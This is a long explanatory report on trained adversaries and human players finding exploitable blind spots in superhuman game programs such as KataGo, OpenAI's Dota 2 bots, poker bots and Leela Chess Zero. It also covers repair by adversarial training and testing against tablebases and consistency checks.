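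The transformer experiment shows that the flaw doesn't require convolution. Two main explanations remain. Self-play may cause the flaw, because an opponent with the same misconception never exploits it. Or deep networks in general may tend to learn rules that fit common cases and misapply them to rare ones. Tseng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because both of their programs were deep networks that learned through self-play. The transformer also kept KataGo's input features and output layers, so those may contribute to the flaw too.

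The team does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack. They doubt that a slightly deeper one would, because theirs was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

The experiment provides less evidence about how little computation someone would need to attack a transformer. The adversary's extra training used 409 processor-days, nearly three-quarters as much as the transformer's own training, and the adversary had already used far more than that to learn to beat KataGo. An attacker starting from scratch would have needed several times as much computation as the defender.

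One of the professional games provided some further evidence, apparently by accident. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger opening against the transformer, gained a large early lead and won. In a second game, he agreed to avoid the opening and lost. Early versions of KataGo were also weak against this opening, and its developers fixed the problem by starting some training games from that sequence. Tseng and colleagues did not have those starting positions. One game is weak evidence, but the transformer appears to have developed two of KataGo's old weaknesses without using any of KataGo's weights or games.

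### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Wu began testing the other prediction in December 2022, soon after he learned of the attack. He changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-made positions with a ring already on the board. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within about two months, KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions had changed greatly and were still improving.

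This training worked very well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of games against that adversary without any search. With 32 visits per move, KataGo won all 50 games.

The success did not last. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against the repaired versions for another 1,155 processor-days, and it then won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings but set them up slightly differently.

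KataGo continued to train on ring positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried again with the December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much of this training. Another ring-capturing adversary won 65% of its games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The team also trained an adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to attack rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It did, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman, so this was a very strong opponent. Training the new adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

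In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the adversary captures the two stones and KataGo then tries to capture a stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had been dead.

KataGo's blunder is odd because KataGo trained with the superko rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from ordinary games, where similar shapes are nearly always harmless. The network's evaluations also don't change when he switches to a different version of the rule.

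The gift attack is easier to stop than the ring attack because the damage comes only a few moves after the mistake, so a deeper search finds it. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the attack against KataGo with one visit per move, but not with 256 or 512.

This adversary did not win a single game against the original KataGo network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the flaw was not new in recent versions. The adversary had probably become too specialised in leading one network into these positions to do the same to other networks.

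In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which learned to build larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Because it started from an existing adversary, it needed only 293 more processor-days of training, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

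### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer wanted to fix the weakness without making the program worse at ordinary Go, so he included only a small proportion of ring positions in its training. Tseng and colleagues cared more about resistance to attack, so they used iterated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a defender take turns improving.

They began with the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had first beaten and the adversary that had beaten it. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, which stayed fixed. KataGo played this adversary in 18% of the training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They completed nine of these rounds.

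With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, although its opponents were playing very bad Go. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they differed in the size and location of the ring and especially in the shape of the group inside it. A human player who can defend against one version can defend against the rest, whereas each version was to some extent a new problem for KataGo.

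The adversary from the ninth round won 59% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. Following KataGo's defences from round to round might have given this adversary an unfair advantage, so the team trained another that had never seen the intermediate versions, again starting from a point before the original adversary discovered rings. The new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

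This adversary found its own way of attacking rings, although nothing in its starting point steered it towards them. It gets KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many weak stones the adversary had left nearby.

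Training for a third adversary started from the finished version of the original. It passes for its first few moves and still wins 91% of its games at 512 visits. Both newer adversaries nearly always lose against a deeper search.

The table lists the attacks on the defended versions of KataGo. A dash means the main results do not include a figure. The last column compares each adversary's total training with that of the program it attacked. An adversary's total includes the training of any adversary it was built from.

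| Defended version of KataGo | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
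| After nine rounds | Bamboo-joint attack | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

### What the defences gained

The clearest gain from training is that a known attack stops working. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took only 282 processor-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final version was only slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. These results give Tseng and colleagues some hope that a program could become hard to exploit if researchers found a way to generate a large variety of attacks with less computation and trained it against all of them.

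Search also protects the defended programs better than it protects the undefended KataGo, which lost 72% of its games to the original adversary even at ten million visits. None of the defended versions lost that often at 65,536 visits. The defences also seem to have reduced the number of ways an attack can succeed. The ring adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce its attack against a 512-visit search. He beat the same network with the large-ring attack on his third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

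An adversary's failure doesn't prove that a defence works. The adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds made little progress against the versions of KataGo they attacked, but the ninth adversary beat all of those versions. Wang and colleagues' original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The two adversaries that stalled against the nine-round version might have done the same with more training, or they might never have improved.

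Tseng and colleagues also judge the defences by a human standard. A program fails if, at any point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could stop the ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the weak group inside the ring before the ring is in danger.

These results complicate the idea that KataGo misjudged rings simply because they were too rare in its training. Adding more rings corrected its judgement of the positions it trained on and of many similar ones, as Wu's account predicts. But even after training on many rings, KataGo could still lose when the shape of the inner group changed. It seems to need enough examples of each variety of ring, because it doesn't learn the general principle from the examples it has seen.

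In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the basic problem is "still unsolved". Even without rings, the outcome of a race between two groups to capture each other depends on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are and whether other groups are involved. Rings multiply the possibilities, and hand-made examples can't cover them all. Wu points out that people can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

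### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Go Magic published the interview in March 2026, but adapted it from a podcast that may have been recorded earlier. KataGo has changed a great deal since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. In May 2024, the project began releasing a larger type of convolutional network, which they did not test. In April 2026, it adopted a still larger one that outside contributors had trained. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the project began switching its self-play games to them in late August. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer.

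Nobody appears to have published an attack on these newer networks. The ratings on KataGo's site do not show whether one would work, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which are not trained to exploit one another's blind spots. The nearest comparison is the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, but it had far less training than KataGo's current networks, and nobody had added ring positions to its games. That transformer had the flaw too, so the switch to transformers probably did not remove it by itself. Every defended version that Tseng and colleagues attacked also lost to some new adversary. It therefore seems likely that someone could still find a working ring attack, though perhaps only with more resources or against a shallower search.

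### Different lineages with the same blind spot

Several teams built these programs separately. The transformer is the most clearly separate from KataGo, since it used none of KataGo's weights or games, but it was still trained with KataGo's recipe. The programs most likely share the flaw because they share this recipe, although the experiments don't identify which part of it is responsible.

Common descent may still affect how well an attack carries over. The ninth-round adversary, which had trained only against the nine-round version of KataGo, won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Both networks descend from the same training run, though different people had defended them in different ways. The original adversary won between 2.5% and 6.1% of its games against the three programs from other lineages. But the pattern is inconsistent, since the ring adversary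 that had trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against the nine-round version. An attack may therefore need retraining even for a close relative, although unrelated programs can share the underlying mistake.

Shared flaws are a problem for anyone who wants to use one program to check another. If KataGo's developers had looked for its blind spots by playing ordinary matches against Leela Zero, nothing would have led Leela Zero to build a trap around a ring, because it misjudges rings too. The matches would still have looked like an independent test, since Leela Zero comes from a different team and has different weights. The adversary that did discover the flaw also resembled KataGo in design, but it was trained only to beat KataGo.

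## What have outsiders found in programs for other games?

Every program in the last section plays Go, and nearly all of them follow AlphaZero's method, so their shared flaw could be peculiar to Go. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest attacking strong programs for other games. Outsiders have found weaknesses in programs for simulated wrestling, the video game Dota 2 and poker. None of these cases is as clear as KataGo's, because either the program was not clearly above human level or there is little evidence that anyone could beat it reliably.

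### Simulated wrestlers, and AlphaZero itself

The idea of training an adversary against a frozen victim came from an experiment on much weaker programs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked programs that controlled simulated robots in two-player contests, such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The victims had learned through self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries reliably beat the victims, although the adversaries' movements looked random and uncoordinated. Retraining a victim against an adversary protected it from that adversary, but a new one could still beat it.

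These victims were below human level. Wang and colleagues also point out that an adversary in such a game can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A robot may fall over if it shifts its weight slightly wrong, but a Go program goes wrong only if it chooses a different move. Beating the wrestlers therefore gave little reason to expect that the same approach would work against a program like KataGo.

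Timbers and colleagues attacked a much stronger program, a replica of AlphaZero trained to play Go with the original code. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, theirs used the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. They tested a standard version of AlphaZero, which learned to predict the final result of each game, and another version that learned partly from its own estimates 25 steps later. The standard version was the weaker player, winning 23% of its games against the other. Yet the adversary won about 20% of its games against the standard version and about 40% against the stronger one. A developer who chose between the two by playing them against each other would have picked the one easier to exploit.

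The programs were far more exploitable than those figures indicated. The adversary's win rate rose to around 90% when Timbers and colleagues trained it first against AlphaZero with almost no search, then in stages up to 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues report this result as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

It is unclear whether the victim was above human level at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of games linking it to human players. It ranked about 300th in the world according to one chain, but was slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, according to another. They conclude that it played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. Timbers and colleagues didn't report any attempt to repair it. Their experiment shows that a trained adversary could often beat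 at least one Go program besides KataGo, but it can't show whether Go is unusual among games.

### The Dota 2 bot that professionals called unbeatable

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a character called a hero and buys items that make it stronger. Both sides also have defensive towers and a steady stream of small computer-controlled units called creeps. Some tournaments include one-on-one matches. In 2017, OpenAI built a bot to play these matches, training it mainly through self-play.

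OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that its bot beat professional players in August of that year, winning 10–0 against the top player Arteezy, 6–0 against the one-on-one specialist SumaiL and 2–0 against the former world champion Dendi. SumaiL called the bot unbeatable. These results are good evidence that it was above human level in one-on-one play, at least against people who were trying to play well and had only a few games to learn how it behaved.

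An earlier version had already lost a game to a professional, Pajkatt, who bought a healing item called a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight that it predicted it would win, then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand because OpenAI had restricted its training to a few dozen sets of items, none of which included one. The team then added Pajkatt's set to the list.

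Two days later, a new version started its games by losing a lot of health for no obvious reason. OpenAI considered reverting to an older version, then realised that the bot was baiting its opponents. In self-play, looking weak drew the other copies into attacking too aggressively. More self-play solved the problem because the copies learned to counter the bait. Until then, the behaviour had helped against copies of the bot but hurt against other opponents, which can happen when self-play rewards whatever beats the current version.

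OpenAI also let the public play the bot at that year's world championship. People played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means, and found three methods that worked:

- A player could get the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared, and repeat this until dozens were following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items made a player's hero faster than the bot's at the start. This allowed an early kill, and the player then had to use the lead to kill the bot once more.
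- A player with very good aim could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five of the hero's first attacks in quick succession.

The first two methods look like tricks, but the third is mostly a matter of skill. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of games the public won, so it isn't clear how reliable the methods were. Irpan (2019) adds in *OpenAI Finals* that the public played an older version of the bot, which makes the contrast with the professionals' results less striking.

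OpenAI wrote that these flaws could be fixed in the same way as the magic wand problem, but did not report doing so. OpenAI (2018) also reported that one of its testers kept beating the one-on-one bot until the team made the training games more random, after which the tester began to lose. This broader remedy could protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, whereas adding one set of items deals with only one flaw.

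### Seven thousand games against OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played five-against-five Dota 2. It trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The training varied the heroes and the items they bought to prepare the program for the wide range of strategies people might use.

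In August 2018, OpenAI let an audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes for one game, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game started, and it lost. This was a weakness but not a blind spot, because the program judged its position correctly. KataGo's estimated chance of winning, by contrast, usually stays high until just before it loses its ring. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* describes two other games that OpenAI Five lost that month, to professional teams, but those teams were better players at the time.

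In April 2019, after much more training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. The win is good evidence that it was above human level, but it played a restricted version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the 117 heroes, and Irpan notes that OG was ranked about eleventh in the world at the time.

OpenAI (2019) then opened the program to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them (99.4%). However, 3,140 of those wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before the main game had begun. Without these, the program won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

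Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once in its public Dota 2 matches. It took 459 games for anyone to win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, but one team eventually won ten in a row. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes winning streaks of three to ten games. OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so a team that found a working strategy could keep using it. Ten straight wins against a program that loses about 1% of its games are very unlikely to be luck. The team may have found a repeatable weakness, or it may just have been exceptionally good.

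Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. Irpan had expected somebody to find one because so many people would be trying. One of OG's players thought his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games, because the program handled limited vision badly. OpenAI retired the program from competition instead of training it against the winning teams, so nobody found out whether further training would have stopped those teams from winning.

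These matches are the closest thing to a large failed attack on a superhuman program. But the search was small compared with the roughly one million games KataGo's adversary played, and years of human play had also failed to expose KataGo's flaw. OpenAI Five may have been more robust than KataGo, but four days of public games are too few to show that.

### Why poker programs aim for equilibrium

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips. Researchers measure results in big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

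A poker player who bets only with good cards reveals them by betting. Good play therefore includes some bluffs, in proportions that an opponent can't exploit. This means a poker program usually has to randomise, whereas a chess or Go program can in principle play perfectly by always choosing the same good move in a given position. Because of this need to randomise, an equilibrium strategy is a natural goal for a poker program.

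The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation. It is a kind of self-play, but it keeps a record of regret, meaning how much better each action would have done than the strategy the program was using. At a given decision, the regret for action a after T rounds is

R(a) = Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ]

where uₜ(a) is the value of choosing a in round t and uₜ is the value of the strategy in use. Both values are weighted by how likely the opponent and the cards are to lead to that decision. In the next round, the program chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret. If the totals are −5 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, it will never fold, call 75% of the time and raise 25% of the time.

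The finished strategy is an average over all the rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from the average strategy. Plain self-play has no such guarantee because it keeps only the latest version. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, every version is fully exploitable even though their average is the equilibrium.

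The basic method also updates decisions that the program's current strategy would avoid, whereas positions that neither copy chooses to reach contribute nothing to AlphaZero's training.

This approach has left outsiders with almost nothing to find in limit hold'em, a smaller game in which the size of each bet is fixed. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, note that the program Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, but no-limit has more than 10^160, far too many to solve the same way.

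Programs for the no-limit game therefore first solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they translated the real cards and bets into their nearest equivalents in the simplified game. The guarantee applies only to the simplified game, so an opponent can profit from the differences between it and the real one.

### A simple search that beat the leading poker bots

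Lisý and Bowling tested how large those differences were with a method called local best response. It needs to know how likely the target is to take each action with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. Every time the target acts, the method uses these probabilities to update its estimate of which cards the target holds. It then calculates the expected gain from each possible bet as

f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)]

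where P is the number of chips in the pot, c is the amount needed to call, a is the amount of the raise, f is the chance that the target folds, and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot, nothing to call and a possible bet of 10. If the target folds half of the time and otherwise loses only 30% of the time, the bet gains 4.5 chips on average. Checking, which means passing the turn without betting, would gain only 3.

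This is a crude way to play poker, because it looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. But Lisý and Bowling used it to beat four leading bots, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. With its best settings against each bot, it won between 3.3 and 5.1 big blinds per hand. Each bot therefore lost more than four times the 0.75 big blinds per hand it would have lost by folding every hand. In the competition, each match between the top three bots had a margin of less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

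Act1 was the least exploitable of the four on this test, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. As with the two versions of AlphaZero, match results between programs did not reliably predict which one was harder to exploit.

Most of the losses came from the bots' grouping of hands. Local best response won heavily even when it used only bet sizes that the bots had prepared for. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes, and it lost 2.4 big blinds per hand once its opponent could use other sizes. They concluded that closely approximating equilibrium in the full game would require a substantially different approach.

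These bots were the best of their kind, but nobody had shown that they played above human level. Lisý and Bowling measured the flaws but did not try to repair them.

Timbers and colleagues later attacked a reproduction of Slumbot with an adversary that learned to play instead of following poker-specific rules. The adversary won 1.26 big blinds per hand, much less than the best result from local best response but more than Slumbot would have lost by always folding.

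### Libratus and repairs made overnight

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. It also started from an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game, but it calculated a more detailed strategy during hands and added to its basic strategy between sessions.

During the day, the professionals sometimes used bet sizes that the simplified game had left out. Overnight, Libratus calculated responses to some of these bets, prioritizing those that the professionals had used often and that were furthest from the sizes it already covered. The professionals' play only helped determine which gaps Libratus filled. The new responses again approximated equilibrium play and were not designed to exploit the professionals' habits.

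Libratus's missing bet sizes were easier to fix than KataGo's trouble with rings, because they were easy to identify and Libratus already had a method for calculating good responses to them. KataGo's developer had no such method for rings. Libratus may still have had serious gaps after beating the professionals, since four people playing for three weeks may not have found the worst ones.

An occasional loss does not show that an equilibrium program has a flaw. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. With a small probability, Obscuro plays a sequence of moves that lets White win almost immediately, so even a beginner who knows the right moves will sometimes beat it. An equilibrium strategy can include such risks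 if their benefits outweigh their losses on average. To show that Obscuro is exploitable, an opponent would have to average better than the game's value over many games.

### Attacks that failed

Successful attacks on famous programs are more likely to be published than failed ones, because a researcher who fails can't easily tell whether the program is robust or the attack was too weak. The published cases also cover only programs that researchers were able to test. Lisý and Bowling approached the creators of all three top bots from the 2016 competition, but the winning team could not take part in time. The two researchers expected that team's bot to be highly exploitable as well, but couldn't check.

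The reported failures are hard to interpret. In one test, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to the bot that distinguished every hand, yet an exact calculation with the same bet sizes showed that a perfect opponent would have won 0.09. Against another bot, local best response won 0.6 when it could bet freely from the start and 5.1 when it had to wait until the third round, so the same bot could look moderately or extremely exploitable depending on the tester's settings.

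DeepStack is a poker program that recalculates its strategy as it plays. Its developers also tried local best response on it, and the attack lost. DeepStack was probably much less exploitable than the older bots, but the test could have missed a flaw that takes more planning to exploit.

Recent work on exploiting poker opponents provides little evidence about strong programs. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to recognise an opponent's weaknesses from previous hands. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, it won about 1 big blind per hand against deliberately flawed opponents, twice as much as a comparable program without this training. *StratFormer* (2026) reports gains against 8 of 12 opponents, the largest being 0.82 big blinds per hand against a wildly aggressive player. Against an opponent already close to equilibrium, the program did slightly worse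 when it tried to exploit the opponent than when it didn't.

Theory predicts that pattern, because an opponent close to equilibrium has little to exploit. But these programs had to find their opponents' weaknesses while playing. An adversary that trains against one frozen opponent for a million games has a much better chance of finding a rare flaw.

None of these cases involves a leading chess program, though chess would be a useful comparison with Go. When Timbers and colleagues tried their method at chess against an opponent that moved at random, it achieved only 90% of the possible score, so a failure against a strong chess program would be poor evidence that the program had no blind spots.

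The cases show that self-play can leave exploitable weaknesses in games other than Go. We can't tell from them how common such weaknesses are in superhuman programs, because there have been few thorough attacks and failed ones are less likely to be published.

| Program | Outsider | What the outsider found | Above human level? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Trained adversary | Reliable wins with uncoordinated movements | No | Worked only against the same adversary |
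| AlphaZero replica (Go) | Trained adversary | Won 90% of games without search, 65% at 800 visits | Possibly | None reported |
| Dota 2 one-on-one bot | A professional and the public | Early magic wand; three other winning methods | Yes, in one-on-one play | Wand added to training; none reported for the others |
| OpenAI Five | 3,193 public teams | 42 wins in 7,257 games | Probably, in a restricted game | None; OpenAI retired it |
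| Four no-limit poker bots | Local best response | Won 3.3 to 5.1 big blinds per hand | Not shown | None reported |
| Libratus (poker) | Four professionals | Bet sizes it had not prepared for | Yes | Some gaps filled overnight |

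## Does the outside tester have to be stronger than the system it tests?

Some of the outsiders that beat game-playing programs were much worse players than the programs. "Stronger" can mean better at the task in general or better at beating one particular target. The two usually go together, which is why a single rating predicts most results in chess and Go. The adversary that beat KataGo was stronger only in the second sense, since it loses to amateurs.

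Wang and colleagues recorded how much computation the adversary used, to make sure that it was beating KataGo by exploiting specific weaknesses and not through longer training or deeper search. KataGo's developers would learn little about those weaknesses from a player that won by being slightly better everywhere.

General strength can still help to find flaws, most obviously when the tester never makes a mistake.

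### Testing programs against perfect play

Martin Müller's research group at the University of Alberta (2024) asked whether people can beat these programs "fairly", without tricks. In general they can't, because nobody knows what perfect play is in the opening or middle of a game of chess or Go. Some endgames are an exception. Chess programmers have calculated the result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and stored the results in databases called tablebases.

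In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modelled on AlphaZero. They gave it every distinct legal position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, except positions where every move leads to the same result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win still counted as correct.

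In the three-piece endgames, the program made no mistakes once it examined 400 positions per move. Haque's longer thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), adds results for deeper searches. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endgames.

| Pieces besides the kings | Positions tested | No search | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
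| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Overall, the program went wrong in about one position in 430 without search, one in 29,000 with 400 visits and one in 230,000 with 1,600. An ordinary opponent would be unlikely to come across errors this rare.

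Haque also tested about 830,000 positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. The error rate was 0.0857% with 400 visits and 0.0278% (about one in 3,600) with 1,600 visits. This suggests that errors become more common as pieces are added, although this was the only five-piece endgame in the study and Haque chose it partly because it is hard.

Without search, the program made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate is rare in the tablebase. This fits the idea that blind spots are more likely to persist in rare situations, as may have happened with rings in Go. But Haque and colleagues did not measure how often such positions came up in training, and the number of positions in a tablebase is only a rough guide to that.

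Searching further sometimes led the program to choose a worse move. In one five-piece position, it chose a winning move with up to 36 visits, then switched to moves that only draw. It did not settle on a winning move again until it had examined more than 80,000 positions. If the network's estimates for later positions are wrong in the same direction, further search can replace a correct first guess with a worse move.

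Go has no tablebases for the full board, but there is an exact solver for endgames in which the players have settled most of the board and the remaining fights don't affect one another. The solver analyses each fight separately, then works out the best order of play. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with this solver on 22 published problems in which White can win by half a point. With a strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move 74% of the time. The success rate rose at first with more search, then fell. KataGo never found the only winning move in one of the problems.

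Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from 126 mostly easier positions. With 500 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of these games. It won every game in another set. Its mistakes often came from taking a simple capture when another move was worth slightly more.

An exact tester can find any error in the positions it covers, however rare, without a theory about where to look. It can't show whether an opponent could steer a game into those positions. Haque and colleagues gave equal weight to every position, including ones that sensible play would never produce, and people composed the Go problems to be difficult. A half-point mistake also matters only in a very close game. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, couldn't list KataGo's errors, but it could reach one from an empty board, in a type of position that the exact solver can't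 handle.

### Learning a game with a known winning rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple way to check whether the player to move can win is to write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

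Suppose the heaps contain 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. In binary these are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001, and three of the four columns have an odd number of ones. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves 2 (0010) in that heap and an even number of ones in every column.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a small AlphaZero-style program to play Nim and gave it this position. Its network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. Even after about four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. The network correctly judged that taking eight would lose, but this didn't lead the search to the right move.

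Zhou and Riis trained the program on games with five, six and seven heaps, then used the winning rule to check the network's predictions of which player was winning. The predictions were right in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, no better than chance. Yet the seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for most of the training before levelling off.

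Two more experiments suggest that the network was a large part of the problem. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. In five-heap Nim, the tables were about twice as accurate as the network at choosing moves, but no better at judging who was winning. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Under these rules, the best strategy is to take one counter at a time, and the original program learned it within ten rounds of training.

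Nim is difficult because the winner depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Changing one counter can reverse the result, so seeing most of a position may give no clue about who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication. Nim is therefore an unusually hard case for this kind of network, and the program was small and never superhuman. Zhou and Riis don't claim that mastering the game is impossible for AlphaZero-style programs. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that also receives the previous position can learn a simpler rule for restoring the balance, so changing the input may remove much of the difficulty.

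Zhou and Riis use the experiment to distinguish a champion from an expert. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, even if it has to avoid positions it plays badly. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. Exact tests measure expertise, so a program can fail them and still be a champion. KataGo's losses to the adversary are more serious because those games began from the normal starting position, and KataGo failed to avoid positions it plays badly.

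Zhou and Riis also describe a chess error from an actual game. Leela Chess Zero was playing Stockfish 12, a conventional chess program with a different kind of search, and failed to see a forced checkmate in five moves. It still missed the mate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional search would normally find it almost instantly. Stockfish's different search method may have mattered more here than its overall strength, but one game isn't enough evidence that Stockfish could reach such positions deliberately.

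### Finding contradictions without knowing the answer

A tester can sometimes find errors without playing well. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for pairs of questions whose correct answers must agree, whatever those answers are. If a program gives contradictory answers, at least one is wrong.

They applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero's evaluations:

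- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the move that the program recommends should not change it much either.
- Swapping the positions of White and Black should give the same evaluation for the player to move.
- In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.

In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A beginner who didn't know how to play the position could still see that the two estimates conflict.

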